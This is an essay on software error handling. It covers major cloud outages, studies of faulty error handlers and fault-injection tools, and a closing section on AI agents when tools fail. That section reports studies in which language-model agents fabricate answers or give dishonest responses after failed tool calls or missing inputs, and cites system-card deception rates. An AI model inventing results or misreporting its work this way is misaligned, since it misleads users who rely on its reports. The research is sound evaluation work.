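The company added the bounds check on 25 July. It also changed its build tools to compare the number of fields supplied with the number defined, and now tests every field with a non-wildcard pattern. It promised to release new patterns in stages and give customers more control over when they receive them.

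### Google Cloud, June 2025

Google Cloud checks every request from a program to see whether the sender is authorised and within its quota, the limit on how much it may use. Service Control, one part of the system that makes these checks, runs in every region and reads its policies from a regional database. Google copies policy changes to all regions almost instantly.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a company whose checkout depended on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's full incident report. Willison (2025) quotes the report's key passages on his blog.

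On 29 May 2025 Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control. It released the code region by region, but the part that later failed could run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the release. The code also had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google turn it on for a few internal projects first. Google believes a flag would have exposed the bug before it affected customers.

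On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the database and reached every region within seconds. Service Control read the blank fields, followed a null pointer and crashed. It then kept restarting and crashing, and customers' requests failed with error 503 (service unavailable).

Google blames the crash on a lack of "appropriate error handling", but what it describes looks more like a missing input check, since it doesn't mention one part of the program reporting an error and another mishandling it. This is uncertain without the code, because some functions return a null pointer to signal an error, and the caller may have ignored that signal here.

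Engineers identified the cause within ten minutes. They had built in a "red button" to turn off the new code path, and finished applying it everywhere within 40 minutes. According to Google's preliminary report, reproduced in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage*, most regions recovered within two hours.

Recovery took up to 2 hours 40 minutes in us-central1, one of the largest regions. So many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all had to read. The usual protection is for each copy to wait a random time before trying again, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not do this. Engineers had to limit how many copies could start and send some traffic to other databases. Recovery also created extra load in Amazon's 2011 outage.

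The outage also took down the system Google uses to publish incident notices, so the first notice appeared about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring either, because it ran on Google Cloud.

Google promised to spread global data gradually, put every change to critical programs behind a feature flag and add the missing random delays. It also promised to make Service Control "fail open", letting requests through when a check breaks. This is reasonable for quotas, since at worst some customers exceed their limits for a while, but it would be dangerous for authorisation, because a broken check would admit anyone.

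### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare's network passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. On 18 November 2025 much of that traffic stopped, in what Cloudflare (2025) calls its worst outage since 2019. The outage began with a file that helps Cloudflare recognise bots.

Cloudflare gives each request a score for how likely it is to come from a bot. A machine-learning model calculates the score from features, which are individual traits of the request, and the file lists those features. A database query rebuilt the file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each new version to its whole network. Cloudflare published the query:

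`SELECT name, type FROM system.columns WHERE table = 'http_requests_features' order by name;`

The query looks up a table's columns by the table's name but doesn't specify the database. Until that day, the account running it could see the columns in only one database. At 11:05 UTC engineers began changing permissions, which made a second database visible. The query then returned duplicate rows, and the file grew.

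The proxy, the program that handles each request, had reserved memory for at most 200 features. Cloudflare normally used about 60, so doubling that would give about 120. The company writes in one place that the file doubled and in another that the rows more than doubled, but doesn't explain how the total exceeded 200.

What happened next depended on which of two proxies a customer used, because Cloudflare was moving customers from an old one to a new one. The new proxy is written in Rust, where a function that might fail can return a `Result`, which contains either a value or an error. The calling code can check which it has received, or it can call `unwrap()`, which extracts the value if there is one and otherwise causes a panic, an abrupt stop. The new proxy detected that the file was too large, but the calling code used `unwrap()`. The log recorded the panic:

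`called Result::unwrap() on an Err value`

Visitors saw an error page. The check on the input worked, but the program's response to the error caused the outage. Of the four outages, this one most clearly fits the pattern Yuan and colleagues found, in which software mishandles an error it has signalled. The program could have kept using the previous file. In effect, the engineers eventually made it do so by hand.

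The old proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who used the score to block bots therefore blocked many real visitors, while customers who didn't use it noticed nothing. A blocking rule could not distinguish a zero caused by the error from any other zero, so this was close to a silent failure. It also did less damage than the new proxy's failure. During the outage, engineers reduced the harm by moving two of Cloudflare's products, the data store Workers KV and the login service Cloudflare Access, back to the old proxy.

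The cause was hard to find because the network repeatedly recovered and failed again. Engineers were changing the permissions gradually, so each five-minute run could produce either a good file or a bad one. The team suspected an attack, partly because Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but engineers did not stop the bad files until 14:24. They then restored an earlier version of the file and restarted the proxy. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, about three hours after the outage began, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

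Error handling caused further problems. Systems that attach debugging information to uncaught errors used so much processor time that they slowed the network. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts and retries overloaded the dashboard where customers manage their settings.

Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks customers' input, and to stop error reports from using up its machines' resources. It also promised more switches for turning features off across the whole network, and a review of how every part of the proxy responds to errors.

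### Staged code, instant data

In all three outages, the company had produced the bad input itself and distributed it very quickly. Google had released the new code in stages but copied the policy everywhere at once. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that Cloudflare released programs, but not configuration data, in controlled stages. CrowdStrike put new versions of Falcon through certification but could change the patterns at any time.

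The companies had reasons to send data out fast. Attackers and bots change their tactics quickly, and a quota that covers the whole world should be the same everywhere. Sending data out in stages leaves some customers with old protection for longer.

Sending CrowdStrike's bad file to a small group of machines first would almost certainly have revealed the problem, because those machines would have crashed soon after receiving it. Google released only its code in stages, which was not enough because the faulty part did not run until data that triggered it arrived.

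### Cloudflare, February 2026

After the November outage and another in December, Cloudflare started a programme called Code Orange: Fail Small to make its changes safer, partly by replacing risky manual work with automated steps. One of the new steps caused an outage on 20 February 2026.

Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, and Cloudflare announces to other networks that it will carry traffic for them. Staff used to remove a prefix by hand when a customer asked. The new task ran regularly, fetched a list of prefixes awaiting deletion from a server and deleted everything on the list. It requested the list like this:

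`/v1/prefixes?pending_delete`

The server's code used this condition to decide whether to return only the prefixes awaiting deletion:

`if v := req.URL.Query().Get("pending_delete"); v != ""`

The request included the flag `pending_delete` but gave it no value. The server was written in Go, where `Get` returns an empty string both for a flag with no value and for a missing flag. The condition was therefore false, so the server returned every prefix, and the task began deleting them all.

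Hochstein (2026) writes in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* that he first thought this was a query with no filter, a mistake he has seen several times. On a closer reading, he noticed that the task had tried to set the filter, but the server expected something like `pending_delete=true`.

The server reported no error when it received a flag without a value, though it could have rejected the flag. The published code handles database errors, but none occurred. This was a Silent failure on the CRASH scale, and a test that looked only for crashes and hangs would have missed it. The task could have caught the mistake by checking whether the list was unusually long, but it did not.

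Cloudflare's tests covered the steps a customer would follow to remove a prefix, but not a task that made changes on its own. The test environment's data was also not realistic enough to reveal the problem. Cloudflare deployed the faulty code 15 days after adding it to the code base.

The task deleted prefixes gradually, which limited the damage. An engineer stopped it after 50 minutes, when it had withdrawn about 1,100 of the 4,306 customer prefixes (25%). Some customers restored their own prefixes through the dashboard. About 300 prefixes had also lost their settings, which engineers had to restore by hand. Tuber and Trumic give the total duration as 6 hours 7 minutes, but their timeline runs from 17:56 to 23:03, which is 5 hours 7 minutes.

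Cloudflare promised to define the format of such flags more strictly and to add a circuit breaker, which would stop changes that were happening too fast or affecting too much. The breaker would limit the damage from a bad list, whatever the cause. Cloudflare has since announced that it completed a large engineering effort to make its network more resilient, including new tools for safer configuration changes.

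### Two outages that began in other ways

A timing fault caused one of the largest outages of 2025, at Amazon's cloud service AWS. The outage lasted from 11:48 p.m. on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the system that maintains DNS records for the database service DynamoDB. DNS records translate a service's name into network addresses.

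One program regularly wrote plans for these records, and three copies of another program applied them independently. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the current one, but was then badly delayed. During the delay, a second copy applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The first copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own, which the second copy deleted as too old. This left DynamoDB with no addresses and blocked later updates until engineers stepped in.

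Each plan was valid, and a check existed, but the check's result was out of date by the time the program acted on it. Testing with invalid inputs would probably not have found the fault, which occurred only when events happened in an unlucky order.

One side effect does resemble the other outages. AWS's Support Center, where customers report problems, depends on a system that supplies information about their accounts. The Support Center's designers had arranged for it to bypass that system if a request failed, but had not planned for invalid responses. During the outage, the system returned such responses, and the Support Center locked out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

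A physical fault started an outage at a Google data centre in the London area on 20 October 2026. According to Google Cloud (2026), an underground power cable failed while the site's second power feed was disconnected for repairs. The controller that should have started the generators detected voltage on the supply side of the disconnected feed and did not start them. The batteries ran out, and customers had problems for about six hours.

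The sensor reading was accurate, but the controller's logic did not check whether the feed was connected to the building. As on Ariane 5, the standby controller ran the same logic as the active one.

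## Finding faulty error handlers

In both Cloudflare's new proxy and the HDFS registration code, the response to an error turned a small problem into an outage. Engineers can look for such mistakes in advance by reading the handlers, usually with a program that picks out suspicious ones, or by forcing an error in a running system and watching what the handler does. The developers of the systems in the 2014 study already used bug-finding tools and error injection, but many bad handlers still survived.

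### Why handlers go untested

Yuan and colleagues reported suspicious handlers to the developers of several systems and read the comments that programmers had left in the code. They used this evidence to suggest four reasons why programmers neglect error handlers. They did not survey developers, so they can't tell which reason matters most.

Programmers often assume that an error can't occur. One error handler in HBase was empty except for the comment "Will never happen". The code it covered created a time range from a given timestamp to one unit later, and creating a range raises an exception only if the end comes before the start. But adding one to the largest timestamp an integer can hold wraps it round to a large negative number, so the range ends before it starts. The empty handler discarded the resulting exception, which could have caused data loss. The developers later fixed it. Even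 a correct assumption can become wrong when someone changes the function so that it fails in a new situation.

Good handlers are also hard to write. A programmer has to work out what went wrong, how far the program had got and what is still safe to do, often for an exception that comes from someone else's poorly documented library. One handler in CloudStack, a system for running cloud services, contains the comment "Why this can happen? Ask God not me."

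Developers usually put new features ahead of error handling when a release date approaches. Java makes this neglect easy to hide, because its compiler requires a handler for many exceptions but accepts an empty one. Yuan and colleagues found five empty handlers in the source code of their own program for detecting empty handlers, all of which they had added just to make the code compile.

Some developers also doubt that the work is worthwhile. One answered a report with "I fail to see the reason to handle every exception", but others were keen to fix the problems. The researchers suspect that many developers realise how important a handler is only after a serious failure.

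### What existing tests cover

Wilson (2022), in *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries*, reviews a study by Lima and colleagues (2021) of how well the tests of 27 long-lived Java libraries exercise exception handling. The tests ran a smaller share of the code in catch blocks, and of the instructions that raise exceptions, than of the code as a whole. Both differences were statistically significant.

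Lima and colleagues then checked whether the test suites could detect faulty handlers. They used seven kinds of change to exception handling to create 12,331 mutants, which are copies of a program that each contain a small deliberate fault. A test suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails. The suites detected 68% of the mutants overall, but more than 70% in most of the libraries.

Wilson had expected a much lower figure, and the result weakens the claim that nobody tests handlers. But well-known libraries that have lasted for years probably have better tests than most software. A library handler may also have a simpler job than a handler in a distributed database, since it can often pass the problem to the caller. And a mutant only changes existing code, so a high detection rate doesn't show whether any handlers are missing.

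The figures are much worse for retries, where a program repeats a failed operation in case the cause was temporary. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024) examined eight large Java applications, each with thousands or tens of thousands of unit tests. Close to 10% of the tests ran code that could retry, but they almost never triggered a retry because nothing failed during testing. Only about 0.1% to 0.5% of the tests deliberately caused a temporary error, and most of those checked only whether the exception reached the right handler.

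That check would miss the most common mistakes. Stoica and colleagues studied 70 reported retry bugs and found that 36% concerned whether to retry at all, 33% concerned the delay between attempts or the limit on them, and 31% concerned how the program carried out the retry. For example, HBase empties a table by deleting its files and creating new ones. If an error occurred after it had created only some of the new files, it retried without removing them. Every retry failed because those files already existed.

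### Reading the code

#### Aspirator

Static analysis means examining a program's code without running it. Yuan and colleagues wrote a static checker for Java called Aspirator, based on the simple mistakes behind some of the catastrophic failures in their sample. For each instruction that can raise an exception, Aspirator finds the catch block that would receive it, and issues a warning in any of these cases:

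- The block is empty or only writes a log message.
- The block contains a comment with "TODO" or "FIXME".
- The block catches a broad class that might cover several narrower exceptions, and then shuts the program down.

An empty handler is not always a mistake. Aspirator gives no warning if the code that might fail changes a variable and the code just after the handler checks it, because that check can catch the failure. It also gives no warning if the code that might fail ends by leaving that part of the program, for example with a `return`, and more code follows the empty handler. That later code runs only after an exception, so it acts as the handler.

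Users can tell Aspirator to ignore further cases. The researchers excluded "file not found" exceptions, most of which did not indicate a real error, and exceptions from close and cleanup functions, because the program is shutting down anyway. Neither exclusion hid any of the simple mistakes in their original sample.

They ran Aspirator on nine distributed systems or components of such systems, and each run took less than 15 seconds. They classed a warning as a bug only if they could show that the handler could lead to a failure, as a false positive if it clearly could not, and as a bad practice otherwise.

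| System | Handlers checked | Bugs | Bad practices | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 4,365 | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| CloudStack | 6,786 | 27 | 185 | 20 |
| HDFS | 2,652 | 24 | 32 | 16 |
| HBase | 4,995 | 16 | 43 | 20 |
| Hive | 9,948 | 25 | 54 | 8 |
| Tomcat | 5,257 | 7 | 23 | 30 |
| Spark | 396 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| YARN and MapReduce | 1,069 | 13 | 15 | 1 |
| ZooKeeper | 1,277 | 5 | 24 | 9 |
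| Total | 36,745 | 121 | 379 | 115 |

Most of these projects already ran FindBugs, a checker with more than 400 rules, on every change to their code. Aspirator found 500 additional bugs and bad practices, of which 455 were handlers that ignored the error. Only four of the bugs were over-catches that shut the program down, but each could have brought down a whole cluster, and the developers fixed all four.

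In one of the HBase bugs, if a server could not release its lock on a table, the handler logged the failure and let the server carry on, so every other server that needed the table could wait forever. The developers changed the handler to clean up and shut down the faulty server. In the HDFS over-catch, however, shutting down was the mistake. A programmer therefore has to decide what a handler should do, even when a rule can find that it does nothing.

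The researchers sent 171 of the warnings to the developers, who fixed 73, confirmed another 70, rejected 17 and did not reply about the rest. The published false-positive rate is 19%, but the true rate is probably higher, because some of the bad practices may also be harmless. Developers rejected 17 of the 75 bad-practice reports they judged, or 23%. If they rejected the same share of the unconfirmed ones, about 30% of all warnings would be false. That is still manageable, since Aspirator flagged only 615 of 36,745 handlers.

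Yuan and colleagues calculated that Aspirator could have prevented 33% of the catastrophic failures in the four Java systems they studied, if the developers had fixed what it found. This is a best case, because the researchers derived the rules from those same failures. The bugs Aspirator found in the nine systems are better evidence that the rules work elsewhere, but nobody knows how many of these faulty handlers would have caused an outage.

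Cassandra had the fewest bugs per handler. Its programmers mostly pass exceptions up to a top-level function that handles them. Cassandra also had the lowest share of catastrophic failures in the 2014 sample, 2 of 40. This fits the idea that good handlers prevent outages, but Cassandra is only one system.

#### Error codes that disappear

Aspirator looks for errors that a program catches and then mishandles. C has no exceptions, so a program can miss an error altogether if a caller ignores the error code that a function returns. In their 2008 paper *EIO*, Gunawi, Rubio-González and colleagues looked for this mistake in all of Linux's file systems and three major types of storage driver.

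One program traced 34 common error codes from the function that first returned each one to the function where it stopped being passed on. Callers did not save the code in 1,153 (13%) of the 9,022 calls that returned one. In Apple's HFS file system, for example, one function reserves memory for a search and returns an error code if none is left. Eleven of its 14 callers ignored the code and could go on to use a null pointer.

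Callers dropped error codes from about 20% of calls related to writing, but only about 4% of those related to reading. The neglected read errors all arose when the system fetched data before it was requested, which is probably harmless because the system can read the data again later. Ignoring a failed write is more serious. When a computer restarts after a crash, some Linux file systems repeat recent changes from a journal. Gunawi and colleagues made disk writes fail during this recovery and confirmed that the recovery code dropped the error, so nobody would learn that the repair had failed.

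The file systems were also more likely to lose errors that passed between files or modules. Callers dropped 6% of error codes from functions in the same file, 13% of those from other files in the same module, and 16% of those from other modules.

It is less clear how many of the dropped codes are mistakes. About 871 of the 1,153 came from functions whose error codes were ignored by at least half of their callers. For one function, 53 of 54 callers ignored the error, which may mean that ignoring it is safe. Comments in the code suggest that programmers often knew about the problem but had no way to recover or no way to pass the error on. One in the ext3 file system reads "Error, skip block and hope for the best." Gunawi and colleagues therefore suspect that the design of the file systems is as much to blame as careless programming. If so, a tool can list every dropped code, but the harder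 work will be changing the design.

The 13% is conservative in one respect, because the analysis treated an error as handled if the caller checked it at all, even if the caller did nothing about it. It also ignored cases where a second error code overwrites the first before any code checks it. *Error Propagation Analysis for File Systems* (Rubio González, Gunawi and colleagues, 2009) extended the method to detect overwritten codes in four widely used Linux file systems. The figures are for a Linux version from the mid-2000s, and file systems have since become better at reporting failed writes.

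#### Using a language model to find retries

A rule like Aspirator's searches for a pattern, but retry code has no standard one. In 45% of the retry bugs that Stoica and colleagues studied, no loop reran the operation. The program might instead put the failed task back in a queue, or stay in the same step of a longer procedure. The clearest signs that code was retrying were in its comments, log messages and variable names, which a language model can interpret.

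The tool Wasabi gave GPT-4 one source file at a time and asked whether the code retried anything, whether it paused between attempts, and whether it limited their number. Wasabi also used a conventional code-search tool, CodeQL, to find loops that could run again after an exception and had "retry" or "retries" in a name or message. GPT-4 missed about 100 loops that CodeQL found, mostly because they were in very large files. CodeQL could not find retries without loops.

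GPT-4 reported 139 missing pauses or limits, of which the researchers judged 79 to be real. Some reports were false because GPT-4 was given only one file at a time and the pause was in another. The calls to GPT-4 cost about $8 per application, so the main expense would be the time developers spend on false reports.

Wasabi also looked for exceptions that a program treated inconsistently. For example, retry loops caught one exception, which can indicate a lost connection, in 20 places. The program retried in 17 of them, so the other three were suspicious. Wasabi reported nine such cases, and the researchers judged eight of them, involving five different exceptions, to be real problems. Gunawi and colleagues had rejected this approach for finding lost error codes, because it misses any mistake that most callers make.

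The number of real bugs is less certain for Wasabi than for Aspirator, because the researchers themselves judged which of Wasabi's reports were real, whereas developers confirmed many of Aspirator's.

### Forcing errors in a running system

Fault injection shows what a handler does when it runs. For instance, a tool can intercept a program's call to `read` and return −1 with an error code for a failed disk even though the disk is fine. Yuan and colleagues describe LFI, which makes selected library calls return errors and avoids repeating equivalent tests, and FATE and DESTINI, which together inject combinations of errors.

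Many distributed systems keep copies of their data on several machines, so one bad disk should not matter. Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues (2017), in *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance*, tested this on eight storage systems, including Redis, Cassandra and ZooKeeper. They placed a layer of software between each system and its files. On one machine in each run, this layer either corrupted one block of data or made one read or write fail. They then recorded how that machine reacted and what users of the whole system would see.

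A single fault could lead to lost data, corrupted results or an unavailable service. Some systems did not detect the corruption. When systems did detect a fault, most crashed the affected machine instead of fetching a good copy from another one. Restarting doesn't help, because the bad block is still on the disk and the machine will crash again.

Kafka, which stores streams of messages, handled a failed checksum in a way that was reasonable for one cause and harmful for another, as HDFS did with the corrupt client. If a machine crashes while writing a message, the last entry in its log is incomplete and fails its checksum. Kafka deletes that entry, which is safe because the write never finished. But when a disk fault damaged an older message, Kafka deleted that message and every one after it. The machine could still become the leader, whose copy the readers see, and the deleted messages were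 then lost without any error.

#### Reusing ordinary tests

Stoica and colleagues used the developers' existing tests to run the program during fault injection. Their tool, Wasabi, runs the whole test suite once to see which tests reach retry code. It then reruns a selection of those tests and raises an exception at the point where the program would retry.

It does this twice, with one exception and with 100. A single exception shows whether the program recovers properly after a retry, and 100 show whether it pauses between attempts and eventually gives up. Wasabi reports a problem in any of three situations:

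- The program keeps retrying until it has received all 100 exceptions, or for more than 15 minutes.
- It does not pause between attempts.
- The test fails with a different exception from the one that Wasabi raised.

Without these oracles, the method would have missed many bugs and raised many false alarms. About 90% of the tests that crashed did so with the exception Wasabi had injected, which is usually correct behaviour for a program that has given up. In one HDFS test, however, Wasabi injected a network error and the program failed with a null pointer exception. The error occurred before the program had finished setting up its data, and the handler crashed while trying to log that data.

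The method found 42 bugs and gave 21 false alarms. In eight of the false alarms, the program did retry immediately, but this might have been reasonable. When HDFS can't fetch a block from one machine, for example, it tries another, so it may have no reason to wait. Choosing the tests carefully reduced the number of runs by a factor of 27 to 170, and a full check of most applications took about 10 hours.

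#### Combinations of faults

Some handlers fail only when a second error occurs while the program is recovering from the first. Winter, Schwahn and colleagues point out in *No PAIN, No Gain?* that fault-injection studies already use thousands or even millions of tests, and that testing combinations of faults multiplies that number. Suppose there are 1,000 possible faults and each test takes a minute. Testing them one at a time takes about 17 hours, but testing all 499,500 pairs takes almost a year.

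Running many tests at once on the same machine saves time. But Winter and colleagues warn that the tests then compete for its resources, which can change their timing and therefore their outcome. For example, a system may appear to hang only because the other tests have slowed it down.

#### Chaos engineering

Some companies inject faults into systems that real customers are using, a practice called chaos engineering. The best-known example is Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down the company's servers at random. The engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many customers start a video each second, and check that it stays steady when a server shuts down.

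Injecting faults into a live service tests it with real traffic and at full scale. It also encourages programmers to write software that survives the loss of a server, because they know it will happen. The measure of normal service also acts as an oracle for any fault, but it may not detect a handler that quietly loses a few records, because customers would go on starting videos as before. Engineers can inject only faults whose worst outcome they are prepared to accept. They can shut down one server of many, but it would be reckless to corrupt customers' only copies of their data to test a handler.

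### Starting from the input or from the handler

Most fault-injection tools work "top-down". A tester starts the system, gives it some work and injects errors at various points. Yuan and colleagues argue that testers will struggle to find the remaining bad handlers this way, and should instead work "bottom-up", by choosing a handler and then constructing a test that reaches it.

They argue mainly from the number of possible event sequences. They list eight kinds of event that triggered failures, such as starting a service, adding a node or changing the configuration. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences of three events. If each kind had 50 variants, such as which file or which setting, there would be 64 million sequences, not counting the choice of where to inject an error. Some of these events occur naturally only after a system has run for a long time.

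A bottom-up tester could test the handler that shut down the HBase master just by raising the exception. To reach the same handler, a top-down tester would have to produce, by luck, the sequence in which one server opened a region and died and a second server then opened the same region.

Yuan and colleagues suggest using symbolic execution to find a path to each error handler. This technique treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out what values would make the program reach a chosen line. They proposed this use of it as an extension of existing tools but had not built it.

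The evidence against top-down testing is one-sided because a study of failures in released software includes only bugs that testing missed. Nobody counted the bugs that Hadoop's own error-injection tool caught before release. Yuan and colleagues accept that such tools have greatly improved reliability. Three years later, Ganesan and colleagues still found serious failures by testing top-down, with simple read and write workloads and one fault at a time. A team that has never injected a disk error therefore has good reason to start with such simple tests.

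The difficulty in bottom-up testing is deciding whether the handler did the right thing. Cornu, Seinturier and Monperrus (2014), in *Exception Handling Analysis and Transformation Using Fault Injection*, use a program's existing tests to judge this. They raise an exception at the start of the code that a handler protects, as if all of that code had failed. If the tests still pass, the handler has recovered completely. For example, a handler might read a value from a file when the program fails to find it in its cache.

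They tried this on nine open-source Java applications. The paper's abstract reports that 101 of 214 handlers (47%) behaved well by its definitions, but its introduction reports 92 of 241 (38%). The applications were well tested, so the share might be lower elsewhere.

Cornu and colleagues also propose widening some handlers to catch a broader class of exceptions, provided that the tests still pass. Yuan and colleagues' advice to catch only the precise exception applies to different handlers. A handler that reads a value from a file when the temporary store fails can be widened, because that response is good whatever went wrong with the store. Widening a handler that shuts down a DataNode is dangerous, because shutting down is a good response only to the wrong version of the software.

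Wasabi starts from the places in the code where retries happen and uses ordinary tests to reach them. This avoids searching for event sequences, but it depends on the existing tests. Across the eight applications, those tests reached only 135 (42%) of the 323 pieces of retry code that Stoica and colleagues identified. Some of the remaining code responds to error codes, which Wasabi does not inject.

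### What each method cannot reach

| Method | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|
| Rules for bad handlers (Aspirator) | Handlers that take some action, but the wrong one |
| Tracing error codes | Errors that a caller checks and then mishandles |
| Asking a language model about each file | Behaviour that depends on other files or on the state of the running system |
| Injecting errors during existing tests | Code that no test runs |
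| Raising an exception at the handler | Damage that depends on the rare state in which the exception would really occur |
| Chaos engineering | Faults too dangerous to cause on purpose, and small losses that do not affect the measure of service |
| Ballista | Sequences of calls that nobody prepared, and what the caller does with an error code |

Rules, reviews and tests that make handlers run could together expose the simpler mistakes in the 2014 sample, but Yuan and colleagues suggested no way to find the 16 complex bugs, such as the one in HDFS that the client with faulty memory exposed.

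Ballista would probably have found few of the 198 failures in that sample. It varies the values in a single call, but none of the failures depended on the particular contents of users' data, and about two-thirds required several events to happen in a certain order.

In one HBase failure, the master lost contact with a server and began recovering that server's data from its log. The server then came back, started a new log and accepted more writes. The master had copied only the old log when it gave the data to another server, so the new writes disappeared. A unit test can reproduce this on one machine by simulating three nodes, carrying out the same steps in order with any records, and counting the records at the end.

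Methods that start from error handlers can examine only errors that the software signals. CrowdStrike's code read past the end of a list without signalling an error, so these methods had no handler to check and no exception to inject.

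## How AI agents behave when a tool fails or an input is missing

An AI agent's response to an error usually doesn't exist until its language model generates it, so a reviewer can't read it in advance the way they can read a conventional program's error handlers. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports a survey of programs that run models or relay requests to them, none of which rewrote or annotated a failed result before the model received it. Rules like Aspirator's therefore have little code to check. Researchers instead make a tool fail, or remove something the agent needs, and record what the agent does.

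### Making tools fail

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, gave agents 30 tasks in a test environment with real files and databases and a local web server. The easiest tasks need at least two tool calls and the hardest need seven. Each task has a known answer and a second route to it, so an agent can succeed even if one tool stays broken.

In each run, the researchers made a chosen call fail in one of nine ways. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of success. The other six faults, such as a denied permission or a missing file, persisted however often the agent retried. Seven of the nine faults produced an error message. In the other two, the tool returned damaged or incomplete data without reporting an error.

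The researchers tested four language models in a total of 2,100 runs with faults. Another model then compared each final answer with the correct one. An answer counted as fabricated if it stated a wrong or unsupported value, and as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result.

| Model | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 6% | 27% | 68% |
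| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 48% | 33% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19% | 18% | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26% | 55% | 19% |

"Fabricated" here covers any wrong answer, including an arithmetic mistake. Kaynar and colleagues also ran the tasks without faults, but their results tables include only the runs with faults, so it is unclear how many of these answers would have been wrong without the faults.

The kind of fault affected how often agents fabricated an answer more than the choice of model did. Agents fabricated an answer in 38% of the runs with partial data, compared with 15% when the operating system denied permission and 6% when the database was locked. The 38% is probably too low, because the partial-data fault left the tool's result unchanged in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred. Fault type and model together account for only about a tenth of the variation in fabrication, so a lot also depends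 on the task and on chance.

To check whether the content of the tool's result led agents to fabricate answers, the researchers kept the fault in the same place and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35% of runs with misleading partial data, about 20% with an empty result and 16% with a refusal. DeepSeek-V4 did so in 25% of runs with partial data and none with a refusal. The smaller Llama model did so almost as often with a refusal (33%) as with partial data (37%).

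Kaynar and colleagues call the underlying problem "silent ingestion", meaning that the agent accepts faulty data and builds an answer on it. They point out that agents fabricated in 21% of runs where they retried a visibly failing call at most once, but in only 7% of runs where they retried three or more times. This is weaker evidence that retrying helps than it seems, because a tool that returns partial data never visibly fails, so those runs all fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. When a tool refused access, the fabrication rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agents retried.

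*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) separated announced failures from unannounced ones more sharply. The researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for exact values held in fictional company systems, such as an account balance. The test software forced the model to call a tool, which returned a useless result every time the model called it. The right response was to report the failure. The researchers counted a response as dishonest if it gave a value without any warning or gave a false reason for not providing one.

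With a prompt that told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14% of responses to 688 questions were dishonest. The rate depended heavily on what the tool returned:

| Tool's status | What came with it | Dishonest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A server error or a timeout | 0% |
| "ok" | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 45.3% |
| "ok" | A corrupted value | 23.3% |
| "ok" | Out-of-date information | 18.6% |
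| "ok" | A record without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| "ok" | No data | 8.1% |
| "ok" | Data that stopped before the value | 3.5% |

The figures for redacted and corrupted values may exaggerate the harm, because Sethi and colleagues also counted responses that repeated the useless text as the answer. A user told that an account balance is "#Zx!!" will probably realise that something is wrong. An invented balance of $4,182.30 is much more dangerous, but both responses count equally.

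Incomplete data caused the least dishonesty among the unannounced failures in Sethi and colleagues' experiment, but the most fabrication in Kaynar and colleagues' tests. This is probably because the results in Sethi and colleagues' experiment stopped before the requested value, so the gap was obvious. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, a tool might return half the rows of a table, which would look just like a complete, shorter table.

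The two studies' results also differed for errors that the tool reports. Gemini gave no dishonest responses after a server error or timeout, but Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated answers in 13% to 15% of runs after timeouts, network errors and refusals. The tasks in that study left more room for mistakes, because an agent could look for the data elsewhere and use the wrong data. An error message therefore helps an agent respond properly but doesn't guarantee that it will.

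*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) divides faults in a similar way. Timeouts, missing tools and changed interfaces produce error text that the agent sees, while silent corruption changes a returned value but keeps its type, for example by replacing one number with another. A fault tests nothing if the agent never calls the affected tool. In this study, the two faults tied to a particular tool took effect in only 71% and 74% of trials.

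### Removing an input

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the capabilities and safety tests of GPT-5.2, describes three tests in which the model lacked something it needed. Testers removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts, and measured how often the model answered anyway. They also asked questions that required web browsing while every call to the browsing tool returned an error, and set coding tasks they had designed to be impossible.

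| Test | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict rules for the answer's format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient rules | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Real use, all kinds of deception | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The figures are failure rates, so lower is better. OpenAI attributes part of the rise for missing images to prompts such as "Only output an integer", which leave the model no way to report a problem, as with the C function `strcat`. But GPT-5.1 answered only 34% of the same questions under the same rules, and GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under the lenient rules. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 prioritized following instructions strictly.

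OpenAI considers some of the coding failures arguably harmless. When the task did not match the code it was given, GPT-5.2 tended to write the whole program from scratch, which is different from making no attempt and claiming to have finished.

Deception in real use fell by almost four-fifths between the two models, but the rate of deception about missing images more than doubled under strict rules. Users rarely ask about an image that isn't there, so the average over ordinary use can improve while behaviour in one error state gets much worse.

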